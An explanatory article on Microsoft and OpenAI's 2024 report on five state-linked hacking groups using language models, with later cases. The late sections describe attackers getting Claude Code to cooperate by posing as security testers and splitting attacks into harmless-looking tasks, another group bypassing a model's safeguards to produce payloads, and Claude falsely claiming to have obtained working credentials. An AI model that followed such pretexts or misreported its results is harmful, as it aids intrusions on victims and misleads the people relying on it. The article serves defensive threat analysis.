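# Microsoft and OpenAI's February 2024 report on state-linked hackers' use of language models

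## What the companies published and how they found the accounts

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down accounts used by five hacking groups, which they linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, to access large language models. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions and write prose or code. GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, was the best known at the time. The hackers had mostly used the models for routine work such as translation, background reading, debugging and drafting emails, and the companies concluded that this had given them only limited help.

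Microsoft and OpenAI each published a post. OpenAI's shorter post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), names the five groups, describes in a sentence what each had done, and reports that OpenAI terminated the accounts it could identify. It refers readers to Microsoft's post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, for technical detail. Microsoft's post profiles each group, giving its aliases, its usual targets and a list, sorted by category, of what it asked the models for. An appendix defines nine categories of LLM use, but it omits two that appear in the profiles, one for technical translation and one for commands run inside a system after a break-in. Microsoft was working to get such categories into ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Microsoft called the five profiles a "sample"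 of the activity it had observed, so it may have seen more than five groups.

Microsoft had several interests in the matter. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Pashankar's *Nation-State Hackers Use AI to Boost Cyber Operations* (2024). It also supplied much of the computing on which OpenAI trained its models, as CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* noted, and it sells security software. Microsoft's companion report of the same month, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), summarises the findings on the five groups next to figures on how much faster analysts work with Copilot for Security, a Microsoft product then in customer preview. In July 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models, according to Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*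 (2026).

### The groups and their names

Both posts use security industry terms. A *threat actor* is a person or group that carries out hostile activity online and that analysts track under a name. *State-affiliated* means that analysts judge the group to be working for a government or in its interest. *Threat intelligence* is the work of identifying threat actors and recording their tools, infrastructure and habits. Microsoft's unit for this work is called Microsoft Threat Intelligence. Analysts call the habits TTPs, short for tactics, techniques and procedures, such as how a group writes its lures, what malware it favours and what it does first inside a network it has broken into.

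The groups' names follow a scheme that Microsoft (2023) introduced ten months before the announcement. Each full name combines a weather word, which stands for a country or a motive, with an adjective that distinguishes the group from others in the same family. Typhoon means China, Sandstorm Iran, Sleet North Korea and Blizzard Russia. If analysts cannot yet place a cluster of activity, they call it "Storm" with a four-digit number until they have high confidence about who is behind it. Before giving a group a full name, they want to know its infrastructure, tools, victims and motivation.

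A name like Forest Blizzard is therefore an attribution to a country. All five groups had full names, which Microsoft gives only when its analysts are confident of a group's origin. The 2024 post relies on those attributions without repeating the evidence for them.

Other security firms keep their own lists of hacking groups, and the press drew on several of them. For example, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use* (Bajak, 2024) referred to Fancy Bear, Kimsuky and Maverick Panda. Microsoft said its groups overlap with those other researchers track, since each firm defines groups by the activity it has observed.

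| Microsoft's name | Attribution | Microsoft's older name | Overlapping names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia, military intelligence (GRU) | Strontium | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Thallium | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, Revolutionary Guard | Curium | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Chromium | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University |
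| Salmon Typhoon | China | Sodium | APT4, Maverick Panda |

### OpenAI's earlier position

Five years earlier, OpenAI had thought that dealing with such groups was mostly the job of governments and specialist companies. When it released GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-4, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", or APTs, which are skilled, well-funded groups with a long-term agenda, such as those that states sponsor. The paper described APTs as the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model, and the hardest to monitor. It said that governments and specialist companies were better equipped to monitor them, and that OpenAI "cannot devote significant resources to fighting APT actors". OpenAI's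 own monitoring consisted largely of reading public forums, where such groups seldom discuss their work. OpenAI had also released GPT-2 as a file that anyone could run, so it had no record of what people typed into it.

A year later, for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers consulted professional threat analysts who watched such groups. The researchers reported "no discernible difference in operations" since GPT-2 came out. The analysts thought the models might not be worth much investment to a state group, because nobody had convincingly shown that they wrote better text than existing methods, and controlling what they wrote was still hard. The researchers expected this to change once models became consistent and steerable enough.

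That was weak evidence that attackers weren't using language models. A phishing email drafted with a model looks like any other phishing email to its recipient, and an analyst studying attacks from outside would have had little to notice.

By 2023, however, people reached OpenAI's newer models through a website or programming interface that the company ran itself, which let it monitor their use fairly closely, as CyberScoop pointed out. OpenAI's partner, Microsoft, also had the specialist knowledge that Solaiman and colleagues had said OpenAI lacked. In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI, called the 2024 disclosure "one of the first, if not the first" in which an AI company publicly discussed how threat actors used its technology.

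### From a known server to a closed account

Microsoft began the search with the hacking groups it already tracked, more than 300 threat actors that included 160 state groups and 50 ransomware gangs. It had given the same three figures in an April 2023 post on how it names threat actors. Its analysts and automated systems compare the online identities and infrastructure each group uses, such as servers, web domains and network addresses, and look for signs that a group has moved or picked up a new tool. Microsoft said it draws on 65 trillion security signals a day from its cloud, its customers' devices, its Defender security software and the teams it sends in after a break-in.

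These analysts saw activity involving language models coming from infrastructure they had already tied to one of the five groups. Microsoft, which described the activity as "collected from known threat actor infrastructure", shared it with OpenAI so that OpenAI could look for abuse of its platform. OpenAI found and terminated accounts it associated with the groups. Microsoft reported for each group that all associated accounts and assets had been disabled.

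Starting with the users' identities mattered because millions of people ask about radar imaging or want help fixing a script, and such requests are unremarkable in themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) later made the same point about the company's casework generally. It described a "gray zone" of prompts that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and said that OpenAI looked for patterns of behaviour rather than single exchanges. In February 2024 much of the context was Microsoft's knowledge of who was asking. The method therefore works better for known groups using equipment that Microsoft already recognises.

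The companies disclosed that the investigation began with known infrastructure and ended with closed accounts, but they did not explain the steps in between. Microsoft did not say what it had observed. The simplest explanation is that a server it knew from earlier attacks connected to an AI service, that Microsoft gave the server's address to OpenAI, and that OpenAI searched its logs for accounts that had used it. Neither company confirmed this in its post, and other routes are possible, such as a shared email address or files recovered from a hacker's machine. OpenAI also did not describe how it decided that an account belonged to a group, or how sure it was. It said only in general terms that its investigators use its own models to pursue leads, analyse how adversaries interact with the service and assess what they intend.

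In one case, the 2025 report gives outsiders more specific evidence to weigh than anything in the 2024 posts. OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts and linked them to hackers whom other security firms had described, partly because someone had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that had also reportedly sent phishing messages.

The companies also did not say who had read the hackers' conversations. In Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024), which appeared six days after the announcement, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote that the companies could only have known about the hackers' activity by spying on chatbot sessions. His claim goes too far, since the companies could have found the hackers through a network address without anyone opening a chat. But Microsoft also reported that a group asked for a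 phishing email aimed at prominent feminists and that a model refused to help with malicious code, and some person or program must have had access to the chats to learn that. In a later essay, Schneier on Security's *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan recalled that security people had found the hackers' uses of the tools "utterly predictable" and had wanted to know how Microsoft found out.

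### What the companies promised

With the report, Microsoft announced four principles on the use of its AI by hackers. They apply only to actors that Microsoft tracks: state groups, criminal syndicates and what the company calls advanced persistent manipulators, which run long influence campaigns.

Microsoft pledges to disrupt the activity of any identified group it detects using its AI services. It promises "appropriate action", such as disabling accounts or limiting access. If it sees a group using another company's AI, it will "promptly notify" that company and share "relevant data", so that the company can check the finding and act under its own policies. This is the most concrete of the four pledges, though Microsoft still decides what is relevant, and it closely matches what Microsoft had just done with OpenAI. The pledge to collaborate is less specific. Microsoft will "regularly exchange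 information" with other stakeholders, but it does not name them or set a schedule. Under transparency, it promises to inform the public about the "nature and extent" of the use it detects in its systems and the measures it takes, "as appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion. In interviews about the announcement, neither Rotsted nor Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, would discuss the volume of activity or the number of accounts.

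Burt described the ban more bluntly than the written principles do. Burt told Reuters, in a story carried by Carrier Management, that it applied whether or not a group had broken a law or the terms of service, and said "we don't want them to have access to this technology". A group on Microsoft's list would therefore lose access even if it only wanted a translation. The ban did not extend to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Burt defended the difference by saying that AI was new and "incredibly powerful". Yet Microsoft's own post likened some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary use of a search engine, and the group could have kept asking them on Bing under this policy.

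OpenAI set out a four-part approach, parts of which match Microsoft's almost word for word. It said it would take "appropriate action" on detecting misuse, giving the same three examples, and "regularly exchange information" with industry partners. It would also tell the public about state-affiliated actors' use of its systems "when warranted", which is about as vague as Microsoft's phrase. Unlike Microsoft, OpenAI covered only state-affiliated actors and left out criminal gangs. It did not separately promise to warn rivals if it saw hackers using their models, although its general commitment to share information could cover that. OpenAI added that the most sophisticated groups' methods may later spread to others, so it would use what it saw of them to adjust its safeguards. It also conceded that it "will not be able to stop every instance".

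OpenAI has continued to publish such reports. By its own count, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. At that point it was still sorting hackers' requests under LLM-themed headings, with a link to Microsoft's original post. OpenAI published another report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), in February 2026. In October 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covered a further report, on propaganda campaigns. Microsoft's 2024 post now opens with a note, added in March 2026, that directs readers to its newer research on how threat actors use AI.

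## What the five groups used the models for

The five groups mostly asked the models for help with work that analysts already knew they did. For example, a group that spies on North Korea experts asked the models to identify such experts, and a group that writes malware with Microsoft's .NET software framework asked for help with .NET. But Microsoft and OpenAI published none of the prompts or replies, and their short accounts don't always match.

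### Forest Blizzard

Forest Blizzard, usually known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, is probably the most famous of the five groups. According to MITRE's *APT28* (2017), it belongs to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and has been active since at least 2004. It reportedly broke into Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and the Democratic National Committee in 2016. In 2018 the United States indicted five of the unit's officers over operations against targets including the World Anti-Doping Agency and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

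Much of its recent work has concerned the war in Ukraine. Microsoft lists defence, transport, government, energy, charities and IT companies among the unit's targets. In a government advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors described a campaign of more than two years against logistics and technology companies. They thought the campaign was probably connected to the unit's targeting of internet-linked cameras in Ukraine and bordering NATO countries.

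Forest Blizzard asked the models about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and specific technical parameters. Microsoft wrote that these technologies "may pertain to conventional military operations in Ukraine". OpenAI named the same subjects without mentioning Ukraine and called the activity open-source research, meaning research using public material. CyberScoop suggested that the answers could conceivably inform attacks on satellite links in Ukraine, which Russian hackers are known to target. That fits the group's history, but someone in military intelligence who only wanted to know what a radar satellite can see might have asked similar questions. Microsoft concluded that the group was exploring what a new technology could do.

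The group also wanted help with basic scripts, short programs that automate a task. It asked about handling files, selecting data, searching text for patterns and running several jobs at once. Microsoft thought the group might be trying to automate technical operations, but none of these tasks is specific to hacking.

### Emerald Sleet

The link between the requests and the group's usual work is much clearer for Emerald Sleet. This North Korean group, also known as Kimsuky, APT43 and TA427, has been active since at least 2012, according to MITRE's *Kimsuky* (2019). It first targeted South Korean government bodies, think tanks and individual experts, then added the United Nations and targets in the United States, Japan, Russia and Europe. It seeks its targets' views on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy and sanctions.

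Its main method is spear-phishing, or sending deceptive messages written for a particular person or small group. In 2023 Microsoft saw it pose as well-regarded universities and charities and invite experts to comment on foreign policy. Experts who replied with considered opinions gave the group something it wanted, even if no malware reached their computers.

Emerald Sleet asked the models for names and plausible emails. It also asked about publicly known software vulnerabilities. Microsoft gives the example of Follina, a flaw catalogued in 2022 that affects a Windows diagnostic tool. The group's remaining requests concerned web technologies, troubleshooting and simple scripts, including one to detect certain actions by a computer's user.

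The group had done similar research before without a language model. MITRE records that it searched Google for vulnerabilities, tools and geopolitical trends, and used Twitter to monitor potential victims. The South Korean security firm Genians has since found signs that the group was experimenting with models on its own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor their use.

The companies differ on which experts the group was looking for. Microsoft said it sought think tanks, government organisations and experts on North Korea who work on defence or the country's nuclear weapons, which is close to the group's usual range of victims. OpenAI described experts and organisations concerned with "defense issues in the Asia-Pacific region", a much wider category that could include a specialist on the Taiwanese navy. Neither company explained the difference. OpenAI may have summarised the same questions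 more loosely, or the companies may have had different questions in mind.

### Crimson Sandstorm

Crimson Sandstorm, the group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, has been active since at least 2017, according to Microsoft. It has targeted defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology companies, often through "watering hole" attacks, in which hackers compromise a website their victims are likely to visit. It then installs its own .NET malware. Earlier researchers found that some of this malware communicated with its operators by email.

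The Iranian group used the models to generate several phishing emails. One was made to look as if it came from an international development agency, and another tried to draw prominent feminists to a website on feminism that the attackers had built. Feminists do not fit any of the industries that Microsoft lists as the group's usual targets, and Microsoft does not say who they were or why the group targeted them.

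It also asked for code to build apps and websites, collect data from web pages, run a task when a user signs in and send information from a computer by email. The last request fits malware that communicates by email, but plenty of office software also emails a daily report. An analyst could not tell from this description alone which kind of program the group was writing.

Microsoft and OpenAI describe the group's efforts to avoid detection differently. OpenAI wrote that the group researched common ways malware could escape notice, which could have involved only reading. Microsoft reported that the group tried to get help developing code for that purpose and wanted to learn how to switch off antivirus software. Microsoft's wording suggests that the group was building something, but it mentions only "attempting" and the company did not report whether the model helped.

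### Charcoal Typhoon

Charcoal Typhoon, the first of the two Chinese groups, targets sectors including government, universities, communications infrastructure, oil and gas, and IT, according to Microsoft. Most of its victims are in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, but it is also interested in people elsewhere who oppose China's policies.

Microsoft describes the group's requests so generally that they are hard to connect to any of this. The group researched "specific technologies, platforms, and vulnerabilities", and used the models to help develop tools, write and improve scripts, translate text, and draft messages that it might use to win over or manipulate targets. Microsoft named no country, victim or piece of software. It judged that the group had made a "limited exploration" of how the models could help its technical work.

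OpenAI added that Charcoal Typhoon had researched various companies, which sounds more like choosing a target than anything in Microsoft's profile does. Only Microsoft reported that the group used models for advanced commands and for the deeper system access and control that hackers seek after breaking in. The closest activities OpenAI listed are debugging code and generating scripts.

This is the largest difference between the two posts, because the use Microsoft describes is the closest to an actual intrusion. Microsoft called the requests "representative" of what attackers do after a break-in, but it did not report that Charcoal Typhoon was inside anyone else's network when it made them.

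### Salmon Typhoon and the one refusal

Salmon Typhoon has operated for more than a decade, with long quiet spells. It has targeted American defence contractors, government agencies and organisations that work on cryptographic technology, and has used malware to keep remote access to the computers it broke into. Microsoft had recently seen it become active again.

Throughout 2023 the group asked the models about intelligence agencies, prominent people, regional politics, American influence, cybersecurity and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and computing terms. Such questions are unsurprising from a group that collects intelligence on American defence and cryptography. Microsoft thought the group was testing how well the models could find information on sensitive subjects.

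Other requests were closer to hacking. OpenAI reported that Salmon Typhoon researched common ways to hide processes (running programs) on a computer, but did not interpret this research. Microsoft described the group's interest in certain file types and in concealment within operating systems, and took this as a sign that the group was refining the commands it runs during an operation.

The only refusal described in either post also involved Salmon Typhoon. Microsoft said the group asked for help developing code with "potential malicious intent" and the model declined, in line with its ethical guidelines. OpenAI did not mention the episode. CyberScoop reported that the hackers "failed to bypass the model's guardrails", but Microsoft described only a request and a refusal, and did not suggest that the group had tried to trick the model. Microsoft also did not say what the code was for, how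 often the group asked or whether rewording the request helped.

The models do not seem to have routinely refused requests. Both companies described Crimson Sandstorm as generating phishing material, so a model evidently wrote some. An invitation to visit a website about feminism looks harmless, and a model with no information about the sender has little basis for refusing to write it. A request for malicious code is often easier to recognise as harmful.

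### Microsoft's labels

Microsoft sorted these uses under labels that begin with "LLM", such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques". It wanted other firms to use the same terms so that reports on hackers' use of AI could be compared. The table shows the labels it gave each group and whether each one also appears in the appendix.

| Label (without "LLM-") | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | Groups | In appendix |
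|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced scripting | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 | Yes |
| Informed reconnaissance | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | Yes |
| Supported social engineering | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 | Yes |
| Refined operational commands | | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 | No |
| Assisted vulnerability research | | ✓ | | | | 1 | Yes |
| Enhanced detection evasion | | | ✓ | | | 1 | Yes |
| Aided technical translation | | | | | ✓ | 1 | No |
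| Aided development | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| Optimized payload crafting | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| Directed security feature bypass | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| Advised resource development | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 9 |

Reconnaissance here means gathering information before an attack, and social engineering means manipulating people into giving something away. A payload is the part of an attack that does the damage.

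The 17 labels show how the groups used the models but not how much, because Microsoft gave a group the same label whether it had asked one question or several hundred. Fortune (2024) reported that the activity came mainly from Iran and North Korea and less from Russia and China. The written profiles contain no such ranking. The two Chinese groups together have eight of the 17 labels, which is consistent with Fortune's account because a group can try many kinds of use a few times each.

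The boundaries between the labels are loose, and another analyst could easily have classified the same chat logs differently. Microsoft filed Emerald Sleet's questions about known vulnerabilities under vulnerability research, but Charcoal Typhoon's under reconnaissance. It put Charcoal Typhoon's translations under social engineering and gave Salmon Typhoon's a label of their own. It listed Salmon Typhoon's request for malicious code, which the model refused, under scripting, although the appendix has a development label that explicitly covers malware.

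Microsoft introduced the appendix as a full list that included the uses it had identified, but the list omits two labels that appear in the profiles. Technical translation is fairly harmless, but operational commands is arguably the most worrying label in the profiles. The appendix also contains four labels that Microsoft gave to none of the five groups, which cover developing tools such as malware, crafting payloads, getting round security features such as two-factor authentication, and planning operations.

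Microsoft said it had drawn on "other potential misuse of AI" as well as its findings, so some of these four labels may describe uses it expected to see. It may also have seen them among groups it did not profile, since the five were only a sample. In the profiles, Charcoal Typhoon used models to help develop tools, which fits both development and resource development, and Crimson Sandstorm's interest in switching off antivirus software comes close to security feature bypass. Payload crafting has no clear counterpart in the profiles. The appendix does not separate the uses Microsoft had observed from those it only expected, and it omits two that Microsoft had observed. The profiles are therefore the better record of what state hackers were doing in 2023, and the appendix is best read as a proposed vocabulary.

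Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), the successor to the 2024 post, instead arranges its examples by the stage of an attack at which hackers use AI. Three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also worked from cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched misuse they had investigated over the previous year to techniques in ATT&CK.

### What MITRE did with the proposal

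Microsoft hoped to place its labels in two MITRE catalogues. The larger, ATT&CK, gives each technique a number, a description, examples of groups that have used it, and advice on detection. MITRE added a single entry to ATT&CK rather than adopting Microsoft's nine categories. The entry, T1588.007 "Artificial Intelligence", covers getting access to AI tools and falls under "Obtain Capabilities", the heading for things attackers acquire before an operation.

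It came out with version 15 of the catalogue on 23 April 2024, about ten weeks after Microsoft's post, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2024). MITRE lists Blake Strom of Microsoft Threat Intelligence among the contributors to that release but does not say there who worked on which entry.

In the original text, MITRE wrote that attackers may use language models for reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering "and even developing payloads", and cited Microsoft for all four. Microsoft had observed the first three. It also had a label for payload crafting but did not apply it to any group. The word "may" keeps MITRE's sentence accurate, but the cited source has no example of a state group using a model to build payloads.

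MITRE has not classified the groups' activity very consistently either. Its page for APT28 lists the satellite research under gathering information about a victim organisation and, oddly, the help with scripts under searching technical databases. It uses T1588.007 only for a later piece of malware, LAMEHUG, which can query a language model for commands to run on a computer the group has broken into.

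MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), numbered T1682, comes closer to Microsoft's reconnaissance label. It covers attackers who use AI services to collect and analyse public information about people and organisations. One of its two examples is the search for think tanks and experts by Emerald Sleet, which MITRE calls Kimsuky. The entry's first reference is Microsoft's February 2024 post, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. A companion entry, MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026), overlaps with the social engineering label. It covers text, images, audio and video that attackers produce to deceive people, with or without AI, and its example comes from a later campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

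Both entries appeared in version 19 in April 2026, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced more AI-related techniques in version 20 that October.

ATLAS, the catalogue for attacks that involve AI systems, has an entry called "Generative AI" that corresponds to T1588.007. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) dates the entry to 12 March 2025, more than a year after Microsoft's proposal, and does not list Microsoft's post among the entry's references. A separate ATLAS entry, MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands*, again uses LAMEHUG as its example and resembles the operational commands label that Microsoft left out of its appendix.

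MITRE acknowledges in its advice on T1682 that these entries have a practical limit for a company defending its own network. The target cannot see much of the activity, so MITRE suggests watching for related stages of an attack, such as the first attempt to get in.

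## What the finding of limited help rested on, and how it has held up

The finding that the models gave hackers only limited help rests on three claims. Microsoft wrote that its research with OpenAI had not identified "significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely", and that neither company had yet seen particularly novel attack techniques that relied on AI. OpenAI added that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks beyond what publicly available tools without AI could already do.

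Microsoft based its claims on what its analysts saw hackers do with their accounts, so the claims could be true even if GPT-4 could do much more than the hackers asked of it. OpenAI based its claim on earlier tests by outside experts. In the body of its post, OpenAI wrote only that the groups' activities were "consistent with" those tests. OpenAI was less careful in the summary under the headline, where it wrote that "our findings" showed its models' capabilities to be limited, as if the investigation of five groups had established this.

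### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks released with GPT-4 in March 2023. The company had hired security experts as "red teamers" to look for ways to misuse the model, and some of them tested it on software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the source code was short enough for it to read at once, but it did poorly at building exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack.

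Other testers tried GPT-4 on social engineering, including choosing targets and writing spear-phishing messages. It did poorly at listing targets and working recent information into a message. But when it had background on the target, it wrote realistic messages, and one expert used it to draft emails aimed at a company's employees. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was useful for some parts of an operation, such as drafting phishing emails, and might speed up others, such as summarising stolen data. OpenAI also found that it did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or moving around a network. It attributed GPT-4's weaknesses to the model's tendency to make things up and the limited amount of text it could handle.

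These findings are plausible, but OpenAI published little that readers could use to check them. The card's cybersecurity section omits how many experts took part, how many tasks they tried and which existing tools they used for comparison. OpenAI published a comparison with ordinary search engines for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but not for hacking. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and the search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours.

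Other researchers broadly agreed with OpenAI at the time. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), published the day after the announcement, found that AI could help both skilled and unskilled attackers with social engineering and speed up their information gathering. It also found that language models did not appear to be better than existing tools at finding vulnerabilities.

Four months later, a team that included the computer scientist Daniel Kang tested a group of GPT-4 agents, which are programs that use a model to plan steps and operate other software. The agents received no description of the flaws they were meant to exploit. Given five attempts, they succeeded on 53% of the team's benchmark, while open-source vulnerability scanners scored zero, according to IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024). Kang said that AI companies' pre-release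 checks had wrongly found their models no better than automatic scanners. The result suggests that OpenAI's testers had underestimated GPT-4, though the five groups may not have been able to do the same in 2023, when tools for building agents were cruder.

### What ordinary requests can show

In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management, Tom Burt of Microsoft said the companies had seen the groups use the technology "like any other user". He said neither company had seen cyber spies make any breakthroughs. The companies had some reason to find this reassuring. The hackers were experienced and had a strong motive to get what they could from the models. At least one group had been using them throughout 2023, yet much of what the five groups asked for was basic scripts, translations and background reading. This was also consistent with what OpenAI's testers had found.

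But a language model can save a hacker hours a week, as it can an ordinary user. Microsoft itself described several of the groups as exploring or evaluating the models, so their early use did not yet show what they could do with them.

Security researchers use the word *uplift* for how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with other tools. Chat logs alone are not enough to measure uplift, because they don't record how an operation turned out or how it would have turned out without the model.

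In a spear-phishing campaign like Emerald Sleet's, an operator poses as a think tank and invites experts to comment on North Korea. The log might contain a request for a polite invitation, a draft and a few corrections. The table uses invented figures to show how much difference that help could make to an operator who works 40 hours a week and gets a reply from one expert in ten.

| | Research per expert | Writing per expert | Experts contacted in a week | Replies |
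|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 90 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 | 2 |
| Model helps with writing | 90 minutes | 6 minutes | 25 | 2.5 |
| Model helps with writing and research | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 80 | 8 |

The model doesn't make the emails more persuasive, and the technique is decades old, but the operator gets four times as many replies once the model does most of the research. In 2023 the gain was probably closer to the middle row, because OpenAI's testers found GPT-4 good at drafting messages and poor at listing targets. The request for a draft would look the same in the log whatever the size of the gain.

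A proper test would randomly assign similar operators to work with or without a model, then compare the hours they spent, the replies they got and the value of what they learned. Researchers can't run this test on North Korean spies, but professional testers could stand in for them and target organisations that agree to take part. For a real group, investigators could match drafts in the model's logs with emails that reached victims, and compare the campaign with earlier ones. Microsoft runs a large email service, so it was better placed than most companies to do this, but it reported no such comparison.

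OpenAI still had the same difficulty two years later. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to give paid consultations. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails or received a reply.

### Attacks since the announcement

In October 2025 OpenAI reached much the same conclusion as in 2024, finding no evidence that its models had given hackers new tactics or "novel offensive capabilities". One set of Chinese-language users mostly wanted "incremental efficiency" in writing phishing emails and fixing their tools, and they did not correct implausible contact details in their email signatures. A Russian-speaking malware developer seemed more committed, returning to the same code across several conversations. OpenAI took this as a sign of continuing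 development rather than occasional testing.

The conclusion had changed surprisingly little, even though OpenAI's models had improved a great deal since GPT-4. This is probably partly because OpenAI asked whether hackers had gained abilities that they could not have got from public sources. A model can save a hacker weeks of work without providing any such abilities.

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more serious case. The company had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, and had confirmed a handful of break-ins. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude looked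 for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it extracted. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. Security researchers soon questioned the figure and the evidence behind it. Anthropic based its estimate partly on the pace of the requests, sometimes several a second, and on how much more data went into the model than came out as text. This is good evidence that software was driving Claude, but it doesn't show how much of the work to credit to Claude rather than to the software or the people who built it. Anthropic did not explain how it counted tasks, and its report included no server addresses or file signatures that other firms could use to look for the same campaign.

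Anthropic also reported weaknesses in the operation. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. They also relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Yet Anthropic said they got into organisations including major technology companies and government agencies. If that is right, the attack was significant whatever the exact percentage.

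Microsoft did not think such attacks were common yet. In *AI as tradecraft*, published in March 2026, it distinguished between using AI as an accelerator and using it as a weapon. Most of the use it saw was as an accelerator, with a model drafting text or debugging malware while people chose the targets and decided what to deploy. It had seen hackers experiment with agents, but not on a large scale, and it thought unreliability and operational risk were holding them back. A North Korean group that Microsoft calls Coral Sleet had gone further than most, using agents to create fake company websites, set up servers and test malware. The group also bypassed a model's safeguards to produce new payloads, which Microsoft had not reported any of the five groups doing in 2024.

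In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig announced what it believed was the first ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. The attacker, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, used a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to steal credentials, then took over and encrypted a company's database, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. ThaiCERT's *JADEPUFFER Operation Found Using an LLM Agent to Conduct Automated Ransomware Attacks* (2026) called it only "potentially" the first.

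Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel pointed out that a person, apparently an unskilled one, was still directing the model (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). The attacker had neither stored the keys needed to decrypt the data nor supplied a bitcoin address for the ransom. JadePuffer was therefore poorly designed for extortion, but it could still do serious damage, since a victim without backups would lose the data even if it was willing to pay.

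The strongest evidence came in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). One case was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian group. The hackers used Claude to automate much of their work, from registering web domains and sending phishing emails to extracting stolen data, and took mail records from at least eight organisations.

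Anthropic defined uplift in that report as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considered the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it had no comparison group. It also chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are. But together with the 2025 campaign, they show that hackers have now carried out significant attacks with closely monitored models. Microsoft's claim may well still be true of the accounts it and OpenAI were watching in 2023.

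### Whether the techniques are new

The claim that hackers were not using particularly novel techniques has held up better. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers used language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks.

Microsoft took a similar view in *AI as tradecraft*. It found that once hackers had broken in, they used models to understand unfamiliar networks and adapt their tools, which sped up existing work "rather than introducing fundamentally new behaviors". Its advice to defenders included familiar measures, such as requiring more than a password to sign in and training staff to recognise phishing.

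Some of Anthropic's September cases are harder to classify. A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates ran Claude around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, or flaws unknown to the manufacturer, in a month. A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used the exploit to break into at least four sites. The Russian operation's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it escaped detection.

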